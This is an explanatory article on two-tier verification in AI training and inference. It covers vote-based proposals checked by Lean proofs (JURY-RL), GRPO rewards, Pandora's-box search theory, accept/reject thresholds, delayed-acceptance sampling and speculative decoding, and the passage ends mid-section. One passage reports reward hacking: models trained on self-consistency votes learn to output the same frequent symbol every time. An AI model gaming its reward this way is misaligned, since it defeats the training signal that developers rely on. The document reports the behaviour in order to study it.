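# Two-tier verification: cheap signals propose, an expensive oracle decides

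## How a two-tier pipeline works

Two-tier verification splits judgement in AI systems into two stages. A fast but fallible signal, such as a majority vote among sampled answers, selects candidates for closer checking. A slow but trusted check, such as a formal proof, a laboratory test or an expert's reading, then determines which of them the system accepts. Developers use it to train language models, filter answers before a user sees them, and search for new results in mathematics and science.

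*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training a language model without an answer key, and illustrates it with a maths problem. If x and y are positive and 3x + 4y < 72, how large can xy(72 − 3x − 4y) get? The model writes eight solutions. Suppose five end in 1152, two in 864 and one in 1296 (these counts are invented, but the procedure is the paper's). A script counts the answers and sends only the most common one, 1152, to a proof pipeline. There a second model translates the problem and the proposed answer into Lean, a formal language whose core program checks every step of a proof mechanically. It produces up to eight translations, and a third model selects one that matches the original in meaning. A fourth model then makes up to sixteen attempts at a proof. If Lean accepts one, the five solutions that ended in 1152 earn a reward of 1 and the other three earn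 0. If every attempt fails, no solution earns a reward for matching the most common answer. In this example, the expression reaches 1152 at x = 8 and y = 6, and Lean accepted a proof that it can go no higher.

The paper's subtitle, "Votes Propose, Proofs Dispose", summarizes the procedure. It echoes "Man proposes, but God disposes", a line translated from Thomas à Kempis's fifteenth-century devotional book *The Imitation of Christ*.

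The vote in this example is a *cheap signal*, a fallible indication of quality that takes few resources to produce. A reward model's score, a judge model's verdict or a surrogate's prediction can do the same job. The answer the vote selects for checking is the *proposal*. Researchers usually call this a "majority" vote, but the winner needs only a plurality, so three votes out of eight can be enough. The proof pipeline is the *oracle*, the most trusted and most resource-intensive check in the system. Despite the name, an oracle can be wrong or fail to reach a verdict.

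"Cheap signal" and "oracle" describe roles in a particular pipeline. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) uses the terms "weak" and "strong" verification. It classes code execution as weak when it certifies only a narrow aspect of an answer, and treats human inspection as the typical strong check. In a pipeline with no human reader, the same code test may be the best check available and therefore serve as the oracle.

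An *inconclusive case* is a candidate that the oracle has neither confirmed nor refuted. Such cases are common with proofs, because the prover in the example looks only for proofs, not disproofs. If all sixteen attempts fail, the verifier of Chen and colleagues returns 0, whether the answer is wrong or is right but hard to prove. The number of inconclusive cases depends partly on the number of proof attempts. Their pipeline certified about 30% of the right answers with one attempt per proposal and nearly 90% with sixteen. In a training run with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the share of proposals that ended without a proof fell from 47.0% at the start to 29.3% at the last checkpoint.

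### Nominating, discarding and accepting

A cheap signal can do three things in a pipeline: nominate candidates for the oracle to examine, discard candidates permanently before the oracle sees them, and accept or reward candidates without an oracle call. Designs differ largely in which of these they allow. Kiyani and colleagues study systems that allow all three: they accept candidates with high scores, reject those with low scores, and send only the ones in between to the oracle.

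Under the *propose-only rule*, a cheap signal may choose what the oracle examines, but it may not accept or reward anything itself. This is because a bad nomination wastes an oracle call, while a bad acceptance puts an error into the output or the training data. *JURY-RL* follows the rule strictly whenever a proof succeeds. Its fallback for inconclusive cases, ResZero, is looser. It gives the unproved plurality answer a negative reward, but it uses vote counts to spread rewards and penalties over the remaining answers.

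Under this rule, the first tier can still discard right answers by not nominating them. When the budget allows one oracle call per problem, sending 1152 to the oracle means dropping 864 and 1296 unchecked. If either was right, nobody would find out. For example, if a model solves a hard problem once in eight tries but gives the same wrong answer twice, its only right answer loses by two votes to one.

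Chen and colleagues measured this loss with an answer key they kept out of training. At the start of the Qwen2.5-7B run, the plurality answer was wrong in 49.1% of groups, but only 7.6% of all groups had a wrong plurality answer and at least one right answer among the minority. The 7.6% share rose to 9.3% in mid-training and fell to 5.4% by the last checkpoint. It stayed small because in roughly 78 to 85% of the groups with a wrong plurality answer, none of the eight solutions was right, so a second or third oracle call would usually have found nothing. These results are specific to this model and these school-competition problems. The loss from nominating only the plurality answer should be larger where right answers are rarer and more scattered.

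### Two kinds of error

A *false acceptance* lets a wrong candidate through, and a *false rejection* discards a right one. The problem whose answer is 1152 also led to a false rejection. Chen and colleagues gave the problem and its correct answer to a language model acting as judge. The judge assumed by "symmetry" that x equals y, although the constraint treats the two numbers differently, and rejected the correct answer.

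Two ratios summarise how often such errors happen. *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are right, and *recall* is the share of right candidates that the check accepts. If a check accepts ten candidates, eight of them right, its precision is 80%. If it also rejects eight right ones, its recall is 50%. On the training problems, Chen and colleagues measured a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 88.0% for the Lean pipeline, compared with 75.9% and 96.1% for a judge model. The table converts these percentages to counts for 1,000 proposals, of which 509 are right, the same proportion as at the start of the run above.

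| Out of 1,000 proposals | Lean pipeline | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 448 | 489 |
| Wrong but accepted | 82 | 155 |
| Right but not accepted | 61 | 20 |
| Wrong and not accepted | 409 | 336 |

The Lean column totals 530 acceptances, matching the 53.0% of proposals that obtained a proof at that checkpoint. The judge misses fewer right answers but accepts nearly twice as many wrong ones.

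The oracle accepted 82 wrong answers even though it is built on formal proof. Chen and colleagues attribute these errors to the steps before the proof. Lean's core guarantees that an accepted proof is valid, but the proven statement may differ from the original problem. The check for bad translations is itself a language model's opinion, so this oracle contains a cheap signal.

Precision also depends on how many of the cheap signal's proposals are right. In the table, the Lean pipeline accepts 82 of 491 wrong proposals, about one in six. If only 100 of the 1,000 proposals were right and the error rates stayed the same, it would accept 88 right answers and about 150 wrong ones, and its precision would drop to 37%. It is therefore useful to have error rates that don't depend on the mix of right and wrong candidates. Kiyani and colleagues measure incorrect acceptances as a share of all wrong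 candidates, and incorrect rejections as a share of all right ones. For the Lean pipeline, these rates are 17% and 12%, counting an unproved right answer as rejected.

### From a verdict to a training signal

Many pipelines use the oracle's verdict to decide which answer a user sees, but *JURY-RL* uses it to train a model, so the verdict must be converted into a numerical reward. The general method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods used a reward model, a second network that scores answers as a substitute for human preferences. RLVR replaces that score with a verification function, typically a program that compares the final answer with an answer key. *JURY-RL* replaces the key with the vote and the proof.

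A separate procedure turns the rewards into changes in the model. The one that matters here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in the DeepSeekMath project. The model samples a *group* of G answers to the same problem, and each sampled answer is a *rollout*. Every rollout i receives a reward r_i, from which GRPO computes an *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (std + ε)

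The mean and standard deviation (std) are computed over the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *OR Else* (2026) explains that the advantage is positive for an answer that scored above its group's mean and negative for one that scored below it. Training then makes every token of a positive rollout somewhat more likely and every token of a negative rollout less likely. A cap limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, and a penalty discourages drift away from a reference copy of the model.

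Take the group from the opening example, and suppose that the proof of 1152 succeeds. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.625 and their standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or about 0.484. Each of the five proved rollouts gets (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ +0.77, and each of the other three gets (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ −1.29. (Some implementations divide by G − 1 when they compute the standard deviation; the values then shrink to +0.72 and −1.21.)

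According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a completion's advantage depends entirely on its value relative to other completions from the same prompt. Training therefore reinforces a rare success strongly. If only one rollout in eight had earned the reward, its advantage would have been +2.65 and that of each of the others −0.38.

The formula does not account for whether the rewarded answers are correct. Suppose instead that five rollouts had ended in 864 and three in 1152, and that the vote alone had determined the reward. Each of the five wrong rollouts would have received +0.77, and each of the three correct ones −1.29. A false acceptance in training therefore reinforces the error and also weakens the correct answer. A correct answer that the oracle fails to prove does less harm if the whole group earns 0, because the model then learns nothing from the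 group rather than something false. This asymmetry is the best argument for preferring a precise oracle to one with high recall.

If all eight rewards are equal, however, the model learns nothing about the problem from them, whether the answers were all right, all wrong or all unproved. Each reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero, and so is every advantage. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a large open-source training system, points out that such a group produces no policy gradient, the part of the update that comes from rewards. Its solution is to discard problems on which the model is always right or always wrong, and to keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. The update may not be zero even without a policy gradient, because the GRPO objective, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes it out, also contains a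 penalty for drifting from the reference model. That penalty can still pull the model back towards its starting point.

This is a practical problem for a two-tier pipeline. Chen and colleagues train on batches of 128 problems, and 47.0% of proposals are unproved at the start. If inconclusive cases received a reward of 0, about 60 groups in each batch would contribute nothing. Those are also the groups on which the prover has used all its attempts.

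### Why divide the judgement at all

Counting votes takes almost no compute, needs no human labels, and works on any problem with a short final answer. Using the vote directly as the reward would be simpler than consulting an oracle, but training then changes what the vote measures. A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can improve its score by becoming more uniform, and Chen and colleagues describe a crude version in which it puts the same frequent symbol in the answer box every time. He and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found across several methods that training on rewards drawn from the model itself first helps and then hurts. *CoVerRL* (2026) calls the problem with votes the "consensus trap", yet it still uses majority votes as noisy but informative supervision for training a verifier. That combination supports the propose-only rule fairly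 well, since it suggests that a signal too weak to set rewards can still be useful for choosing what to check.

The opposite simplification, sending everything to the oracle, takes too long. One training step of Qwen2.5-7B took Chen and colleagues about 100 seconds without any verification. Checking one proposal for each of the 128 problems added about 200 seconds with the Lean pipeline, when none of the answers had come up before, and about 80 seconds with the judge model. A batch contains 1,024 rollouts, so checking every distinct answer could require up to eight times as many oracle calls. Storing past verdicts reduces the number of calls later in training, when the same answers recur.

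The vote cannot accept a proposal, but its accuracy also strongly affects how much compute the prover uses. The prover stops at its first success, so a right proposal often needs only a few attempts, while a wrong one normally uses all sixteen.

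## Theory: which candidates are worth an oracle call

Choosing which candidates to send to an oracle is a search problem. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solved its basic form. A searcher named Pandora faces closed boxes, each with a prize of unknown size. She knows the odds for each box and pays a fee to open one. She can stop at any time, but she keeps only the best prize she has found. In a two-tier pipeline, the boxes are candidates, the fee is the resources an oracle call uses, and the cheap signal provides the odds.

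### Weitzman's rule

Weitzman condensed each box into a single number, its reservation price. Suppose the searcher already holds a prize worth z. Opening a box that contains x gains her x − z if x is larger, and nothing otherwise. The reservation price is the z at which the expected gain just equals the fee c (leaving out delays, which Weitzman also treats):

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

The best policy is to keep opening the closed box with the highest reservation price until the best prize found so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Each box's reservation price depends only on that box.

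With an oracle, the prize usually takes one of two values. A candidate is right with probability p and then worth v, or it is wrong and worth nothing. The expected gain is p(v − z), and setting it equal to c gives

z = v − c/p

If all candidates have the same v and c, then z rises with p, so the searcher tests them in descending order of p and stops at the first success. A searcher with no success yet should make a call only if z is above zero, which means p > c/v. With c = 1 and v = 5, no candidate below p = 0.2 is worth a call. The reservation price z is 3 at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 0.25. At p = 0.1 it is −5, because a success worth 5 then takes ten calls on average.

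When payoffs differ, the candidate most likely to succeed is not always the best one to try first. Weitzman gives the example of a firm with two research projects that serve the same purpose. Alpha will save the firm either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega will save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Alpha also costs less and finishes sooner, and on its own it is worth 55.5, compared with 19.7 for omega. The firm should still start with omega, because success ends the search and the firm can turn to alpha if omega fails. Starting with omega yields 56.3, while starting with alpha yields 55.9. A pipeline meant to find rare but valuable results therefore loses some value if it ranks candidates by probability alone.

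Pandora keeps only one prize, but a training run can use every answer the oracle confirms, so each problem in a batch can be judged separately. A call is still worth making only if the probability that the oracle confirms the answer exceeds c/v, and the order of calls matters only if the budget runs out. *JURY-RL* does not apply this cut-off and sends the plurality answer to the prover however small the plurality. That is the right policy only if even the weakest proposals have a probability above c/v.

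The rule can also fail when the number of calls has a hard limit. If the firm could investigate only one project, it should choose alpha. Weitzman points out that his rule does not determine which m of n boxes to open, although it gives the right order once those m are chosen.

The theory also assumes that p is known and free to obtain. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies Weitzman's stopping rule to repeated sampling from one language model with an unknown reward distribution. If an adversary may choose that distribution, no single stopping policy can guarantee a bounded loss relative to a searcher who knows it. *Combinatorial Selection with Costly Information* (2024) includes the cost of the cheap signal. The searcher may pay a small fee to peek into a box, but must still pay the full fee before taking the box. Deciding in advance which boxes to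 peek into and which to open directly keeps the total cost within a factor of √2 of the minimum. However, the peek in that model reveals the true value, unlike a vote or a judge's score.

### Rival answers to one problem

Weitzman assumes that the boxes are independent, but rival answers to the same problem are not, since at most one of them is right. If we treat the vote shares in the opening example as probabilities, which overstates the vote's reliability, the answers 1152, 864 and 1296 have p = 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. With the cut-off at 0.2, 1296 does not qualify for a call at first. If the oracle refutes 1152, however, the probabilities of 864 and 1296 rise to 0.67 and 0.33, and both clear the cut-off. A failed search for a proof shifts the probabilities less than a refutation does, because the search can also fail when the answer is right.

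Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) study this case with exactly one winning box in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. Each verification multiplies the final reward by a factor γ below 1, and the searcher may commit to a box without opening it. Their policy is to verify the likeliest remaining box, and to commit as soon as one box's probability exceeds γ. Committing above γ is always optimal, because any further check caps the reward at γ. Their claim that verifying is optimal below γ holds for two boxes but can fail for three. For example, with the probabilities above and γ = 0.65, committing to 1152 immediately gives an expected reward of 0.625, while checking it first gives about 0.57.

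*Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) proves a limit on the probability of finding an answer with n calls to a verifier that never errs and only accepts or rejects whole answers. That probability is at most the combined probability of the n + 1 most likely answers. The extra answer is a final guess, which the searcher may output unchecked after n rejections. In the example, the success rate is 62.5% with no calls, 87.5% with one, and 100% with two. The propose-only rule forbids the unchecked guess, so each of these success rates takes one more call.

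One extra call is small compared with the number needed without any cheap signal. If all 2^k answers of k bits are equally likely, certainty takes 2^k − 1 verifications, or 1,023 for ten bits. Each well-placed bit of outside information roughly halves the number of calls, so three such bits reduce it from 1,023 to 127. Yueksel also shows that placement matters, since two sources can carry the same amount of information but differ greatly in how many calls they save. Lean has checked nearly all of these theorems, given two published results that the proofs assume.

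### Accepting without a call

In Weitzman's model, Pandora must open a box before she can keep it, just as the propose-only rule requires an oracle call before a candidate is accepted. This requirement is much of the reason his solution is simple. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) lets the searcher take a box unopened. With a single box, she takes it unopened if her alternative is poor, leaves it if the alternative is good, and pays to open it if the alternative is in between.

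With several boxes, the option to take one unopened can change the best order for opening them. In Doval's example, a student has offers from two schools. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to him, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. School B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability, and a visit to either costs 0.25. A has the higher reservation price, 4 against 2.5, so under Weitzman's rule he visits A first. If he may enrol without a visit, he should start with B, because he can then accept A unseen if B turns out to be worthless. Visiting B first is worth 2.625 on average, and visiting A first 2.5625. With a third school, what he learns on the first visit can determine which school he should visit next, so no fixed ranking works.

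*Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) reports no evidence that this version is easier than PSPACE-complete problems, the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) proves a hardness result and gives an approximation scheme. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) offers a practical compromise, using reservation prices to choose among AI models when estimating each model's value takes resources. It compares the policy that inspects everything with policies that hold back one box to take uninspected. Besides being safer, the propose-only rule therefore keeps the search easy to plan.

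### Two thresholds

Kiyani and colleagues avoid the ordering problem by judging each candidate separately. Each candidate comes with a score W between 0 and 1. The best policy minimises

Pr[call] + λ1 · Pr[accept | wrong] + λ2 · Pr[reject | right]

The weights λ1 and λ2 convert the two error rates into units of oracle calls. A candidate is right or wrong according to the verdict the oracle would give. Let α0 be the share of candidates that are wrong and α1 the share that are right. Since Pr[accept | wrong] equals Pr[accept and wrong] / α0, and Pr[reject | right] equals Pr[reject and right] / α1, the objective becomes a sum of losses over individual candidates.

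Now assume that the score is *calibrated*: of all candidates with score w, a fraction w is right. Accepting such a candidate lets an error through with probability 1 − w, and rejecting it loses a right answer with probability w. The three actions therefore cost

- 1 for calling the oracle,
- (λ1/α0)(1 − w) for accepting unchecked,
- (λ2/α1)w for rejecting unchecked.

The choice for one candidate does not affect any other, so the best policy takes the cheapest action each time. Rejecting is cheaper than a call when w is below α1/λ2. Accepting is cheaper than a call when w is above 1 − α0/λ1. Between these two thresholds, the policy calls the oracle. If the thresholds cross, errors are so cheap relative to calls that the oracle is never worth its price, and a single cut-off separates acceptance from rejection. The average cost under the best policy is

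V = E[min{1, (λ1/α0)(1 − W), (λ2/α1)W}]

The lower threshold is Weitzman's cut-off in different notation. The ratio λ2/α1 is the loss from discarding one right answer, measured in oracle calls, so it equals v/c. If this ratio is 5, the threshold is again 0.2. The upper threshold has no counterpart in Weitzman's problem, because Pandora cannot accept a candidate without checking it.

Chow derived an early version of this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. Engineers call this the reject option, but a "rejected" input often goes to a person for a manual decision, so it corresponds to an oracle call, not a discarded candidate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class form. If an error costs 1 and abstaining costs c, the system answers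 yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers no when it is below c, and abstains in between. Setting both error costs in the formula above to 1/c produces the same two thresholds.

Suppose W takes the values 0.05, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95 equally often. Their mean is 0.5, so α0 = α1 = 0.5. Let λ1 = 5 and λ2 = 1. The penalty is 10(1 − w) for accepting a candidate unchecked and 2w for rejecting it unchecked, and the thresholds lie at 0.5 and 0.9.

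| Score | Call the oracle | Accept unchecked | Reject unchecked | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.1 | Reject |
| 0.30 | 1 | 7.0 | 0.6 | Reject |
| 0.70 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.4 | Call |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | Accept |

The policy calls the oracle on 25% of candidates. It accepts 2.5% of the wrong candidates, which are the 5% of those scoring 0.95 that are wrong. It also rejects 17.5% of the right ones, most of which score 0.3. The average loss V is (0.1 + 0.6 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.55, compared with 1 for sending every candidate to the oracle.

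The weights λ1 and λ2 are the weak point in practice because nobody observes them. But a team can work backwards from a decision to the weights it implies. In this example, accepting a candidate unchecked at 0.95 is sensible only if λ1 is below 10, and the team can judge whether λ1 is that low.

### What makes a cheap signal useful

Calibration alone does not save any calls. If every candidate in the example scored 0.5, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but the best action would have a loss of 1 every time and V would rise from 0.55 to 1. The signal also needs *sharpness*, meaning scores close to 0 or 1. If a calibrated signal gave only scores of exactly 0 or 1, V would be zero.

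Kiyani and colleagues measured both properties on MATH, a set of competition problems. They had DeepSeek-Chat score solutions written by GPT-4o-mini and checked the solutions against the answer key. On the easier level-2 problems, the scores were on average 0.467 away from 0.5, close to the maximum of 0.5. The scores were least decisive on level 5, the hardest problems, where GPT-4o-mini made the most mistakes and the average distance was 0.358. Right and wrong solutions were also harder to tell apart at level 5, where right ones averaged 0.64 and wrong ones 0.26, compared with 0.90 and 0.33 at level 2.

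However, the sharp scores were not well calibrated. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between score and verdict, so lower is better. At level 2 it was 0.089, but 92.2% of the solutions were right, so giving every solution a score of 0.922 would have achieved about 0.072. At level 5 the Brier score was 0.203, which is better than the 0.250 or so that a constant score would have achieved. The calibration assumption behind the two-threshold theorem therefore fails in the same paper's data, at least for easy problems. Kiyani and colleagues drop that assumption in their online algorithm, which adjusts the thresholds as verdicts arrive.

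Poor calibration does the most damage near a threshold. In Chow's rule with c = 0.2, the decision is the same whether a candidate's true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. But suppose candidates scoring 0.95 in the worked example are right only 80% of the time. A policy based on the score still accepts them all, and the wrong answers it accepts rise from 12.5 to 50 per thousand candidates. The policy cannot detect this increase because it never calls the oracle on these candidates, but a random audit would.

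Calibration can be easy to repair. Ding and colleagues asked a model how confident it was in its answers to factual questions from the PopQA dataset, and its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 0.618 on average. After they fitted a correction on validation questions, the error fell to 0.029. The correction maps each stated confidence to a better probability, and fitting it requires questions with known answers. It cannot add sharpness, because a right and a wrong answer with the same stated confidence still get the same corrected score. Sharpness requires a better signal or a choice among several. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) takes the second approach, routing each query to one of a pool of cheap verifiers.

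### The price of the propose-only rule

In this model, the propose-only rule is the limit as λ1 goes to infinity. The upper threshold moves to 1, so any candidate scoring below 1 needs an oracle call to be accepted. In the worked example, the candidates scoring 0.95 now go to the oracle too. Calls rise from 25% to 50%, and false acceptance falls from 2.5% to zero if the oracle is perfect. False rejection stays at 17.5% because the lower threshold doesn't change.

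For 1,000 candidates, the policy makes 250 extra calls and stops 12.5 wrong answers, or 20 calls per error prevented. In general, it makes 1/(1 − w) extra calls per error prevented among candidates with score w, which rises to 100 at a score of 0.99. If the scores are calibrated, the policy therefore needs the most calls per error prevented when the cheap signal is excellent. Whether the extra calls are worthwhile depends on λ1. At λ1 = 5 they raise the total cost from 0.55 to 0.675, and at any λ1 above 10 the two-threshold policy would send the same candidates to the oracle. λ1 could plausibly be high in training, where rewarding a wrong answer also weakens the right one.

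Recovering the correct answers that were wrongly rejected takes additional oracle calls. If λ2 rises above about 1.67, the candidates scoring 0.3 become worth a call. The policy then checks 75% of all candidates, and false rejection falls to 2.5%.

### When the oracle errs

Kiyani and colleagues define every error relative to the oracle's verdict, so the oracle's own mistakes do not appear in their formula. To include them, let p be the precision of the proposals, r the oracle's recall, and f its false-positive rate, the share of wrong proposals that it confirms. Out of all proposals, a share pr is right and confirmed, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and confirmed. The confirmed share is therefore

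pr + (1 − p)f

and the wrong share among confirmed items is

(1 − p)f / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Before the check, the odds that a proposal is right are p/(1 − p). Confirmation by the oracle multiplies those odds by r/f, whatever the cheap signal has sent it. For the Lean pipeline of Chen and colleagues, with r = 0.88 and f = 0.167, the factor is about 5.3, which turns roughly even odds into the 84.5% precision they measured. Reaching 99% with the same oracle would require about 95% of proposals to be right before the check.

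When the oracle is imperfect, a candidate also needs a higher probability p of being right to justify a call. Suppose confirming a right answer is worth v and confirming a wrong one does damage d. A call is then worth making if prv − (1 − p)fd exceeds c. With c = 1, v = 5, d = 5 and the Lean pipeline's error rates, the cut-off for p rises from 0.2 to about 0.35.

The next table applies those error rates to the worked example, assuming that the oracle's mistakes do not depend on the score. This assumption may be too optimistic, because the oracle could be more likely to accept a wrong answer if most of the voters also chose it.

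| Policy and oracle | Oracle calls | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds, perfect oracle | 25% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Propose-only, perfect oracle | 50% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Two thresholds, Lean error rates | 25% | 5.0% | 21.7% |
| Propose-only, Lean error rates | 50% | 2.9% | 27.4% |

Under the Lean error rates, the propose-only rule still reduces false acceptance, but it now also rejects some right answers. Of 1,000 candidates, 250 score 0.95, and about 237 of those are right. Checking all 250 rejects 10 wrong answers and 28 or 29 right ones. That may not be worthwhile in a system that shows answers to users, but it can be in training, where false acceptances do more harm than false rejections.

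Mistakes by the oracle also change when a cheap signal is most useful. Yueksel proves that, with an exact verifier and a fixed set of outside sources, a searcher with hard limits on calls loses nothing by consulting all the sources before the first verification. This no longer holds with a noisy verifier. In one of his examples, the answer is a single bit, the verifier's reply is wrong 1% of the time, and each of two sources misses what it should report 1% of the time. The searcher gets one verification and one source call. If she verifies first and uses the reply to choose a source, she errs once in 10,000 cases. If she has to consult a source first, she errs at least 50 times as often. One extra source call removes the difference in this example. But a pipeline that uses its cheap signal only to nominate candidates, and never to check a surprising verdict, gives up the benefit of consulting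 a source after verification.

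## Theory: designs in which a bad cheap signal costs money but not accuracy

A two-threshold policy accepts some candidates on the cheap signal alone, so a miscalibrated signal puts errors into its output. Several designs from statistics and text generation avoid this without requiring calibration. They rely mainly on the cheap signal, then use the oracle to remove its bias. A poor signal leads to more oracle calls or a noisier estimate, but in the long run the result matches what the oracle alone would have produced.

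### Delayed acceptance

Delayed acceptance is a variant of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which draws samples from a probability distribution π that is hard to sample directly. In geothermal engineering, for example, π may describe which underground rock properties fit the measurements from a field, and each evaluation of π requires a full simulation. From its current point x, Metropolis–Hastings proposes a new point y and moves there with probability min(1, π(y)/π(x)). Otherwise it stays at x for another step. This formula assumes that the algorithm is as likely to propose y from x as x from y. Over a long run, the share of steps it spends at each point matches π.

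The simulation is the oracle here. Banterle, Grazian and colleagues (2015), in *Accelerating Metropolis–Hastings algorithms by Delayed Acceptance*, trace the two-stage method to Christen and Fox, who published it in 2005. It adds a surrogate π̂, a cheap approximation of π. In stage one, a proposal survives with probability min(1, π̂(y)/π̂(x)), and the algorithm drops the failures without running a simulation. In stage two, it computes π(y) for each survivor and moves there with probability

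min(1, [π(y)/π̂(y)] / [π(x)/π̂(x)])

The ratio π/π̂ measures how much the surrogate underestimates π at a point. The second test therefore rejects some moves to points where the surrogate overestimates π relative to x. If the surrogate is wrong by the same factor everywhere, the ratio in the second test is 1 and every move that passed the first test is accepted.

To keep π as its long-run distribution, the walk must move from x to y as often as from y to x. This holds if the acceptance probability for x → y, divided by the one for y → x, equals π(y)/π(x). For any positive number a, min(1, a) / min(1, 1/a) = a, so each stage contributes its own ratio. Multiplying the two ratios cancels π̂ and leaves π(y)/π(x).

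Suppose there are only two points, A and B, with π = (0.6, 0.4), and a poor surrogate gives π̂ = (0.9, 0.1). The walk always proposes the other point. From A, 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 of proposals pass stage one, and all of those pass stage two because the ratio there is (0.4/0.1) / (0.6/0.9) = 6, which is above 1. From B, every proposal passes stage one, but only one in six passes stage two. If the walk spends 60% of its steps at A, it moves from A to B in 0.6 × 1/9 ≈ 6.7% of steps and from B to A in 0.4 × 1/6 ≈ 6.7%. Because these flows are equal, the share of steps at A stays at 60%, which matches π.

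However, this surrogate wastes oracle calls. Plain Metropolis–Hastings makes one call per step and moves in 80% of steps, so it needs 1.25 calls per move. With the surrogate, the walk makes 0.47 calls per step but moves in only 13% of steps, so it needs 3.5 calls per move.

Banterle and colleagues prove that the two tests together never accept a move more often than the single exact test. Sherlock and Lee (2017) point out in *Variance bounding of delayed-acceptance kernels* that the estimates are therefore never more precise for the same number of steps, so any gain has to come from steps that take less computation. They cite more than tenfold gains in useful samples per second. But Fox, Cui and Neumayer (2020) write in *Randomized Reduced Forward Models for Efficient Metropolis–Hastings MCMC* that they know of no computed geophysical example in which a fixed surrogate saved computation overall.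 They got more than a fivefold improvement in large examples by modelling the surrogate's error as a random quantity and tuning that model during the run.

A surrogate can also be bad enough to make the walk useless. Banterle and colleagues give an example in which π is a normal distribution and π̂ is a narrower one with the same centre. When the walk is far out in the tail, it gets stuck. Stage one rejects nearly every outward move, and stage two rejects nearly every inward move because the surrogate overrates points closer to the centre. Sherlock and Lee show that the variance of some estimates then becomes infinite, which makes their usual error bars invalid. In this example, a surrogate at least as wide as π avoids the problem. The guarantee therefore applies only in the long run, which may take impractically long to reach if the surrogate is too narrow.

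If no surrogate is available, past oracle calls can supply one. In *Adaptive, delayed-acceptance MCMC for targets with expensive likelihoods*, Sherlock, Golightly and Henderson (2015) estimate π at a new point from a weighted average of its values at the nearest points that the oracle has already evaluated. Careless updates to the surrogate during the run can make the walk converge to the wrong distribution, so they mix the adaptive steps with steps of a fixed kind. *Delayed Acceptance Slice Sampling* (2025) extends delayed acceptance to another family of sampling algorithms.

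### Speculative decoding

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a large model normally needs a full pass through its network for each one. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, and the large model then scores the whole draft in one pass. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) independently introduced the same rule for deciding which tokens to keep.

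Let p be the large model's probabilities for the next token and q the small model's. The system keeps a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token from the positive part of p − q, rescaled to sum to 1. If it keeps the whole draft, it gets one more token from the same pass.

Take two possible tokens with p = (0.6, 0.4) and q = (0.9, 0.1):

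- The small model drafts the first token 90% of the time. The system keeps two thirds of these drafts, since 0.6/0.9 = 2/3, so they make up 60% of the output.
- It drafts the second token 10% of the time, and the system keeps all of them.
- The other 30% of drafts fail. Since p − q is −0.3 for the first token and +0.3 for the second, the replacement is always the second token.

The output is 60% first token and 40% second token, which is exactly p. The system accepted 70% of the drafts. In general, the acceptance rate is the sum of min(p, q) over all tokens, or 1 − ½ Σ|p − q| (*Speculative Speculative Decoding*, 2026), so it measures how close the cheap signal is to the oracle.

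The replacement step matters as much as the acceptance test. A simpler version draws the replacement from p. In the example, the first token would then appear 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 78% of the time, which biases the output towards the small model. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this approximate version is also widely used. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) describes a third version, greedy decoding, which keeps a drafted token only if it is the large model's most likely one. This reproduces what the large model would write if it always chose its most likely token, but not the variety of its sampled output.

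A bad draft model does less damage here than a bad surrogate does in delayed acceptance. If the system drafts four tokens and each has an independent 70% chance of being accepted, a pass yields 1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ ≈ 2.8 tokens on average. At a 20% chance, it yields 1.25. A pass always yields at least one token, because a rejection always produces a replacement, so the worst outcome is wasted drafting time.

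"Accuracy" in this design means faithfulness to the large model, so any mistakes that model makes remain in the output. The design also requires an oracle that assigns probabilities to all the alternatives. A proof checker can confirm 1152, but if it rejects 1152, it cannot supply a replacement.

### Double sampling and prediction-powered inference

For oracles that only return verdicts, a statistical correction is available. It applies to averages, such as the share of a model's answers that are right. Survey statisticians call the basic scheme double sampling: they take a cheap measurement on a large sample and an accurate one on a small sample. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) develops the idea for cases where a machine-learning model supplies the cheap measurements. Let f be a judge model's verdict on an answer and y the oracle's, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The estimate is

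mean of f over the large sample + mean of (y − f) over the small sample
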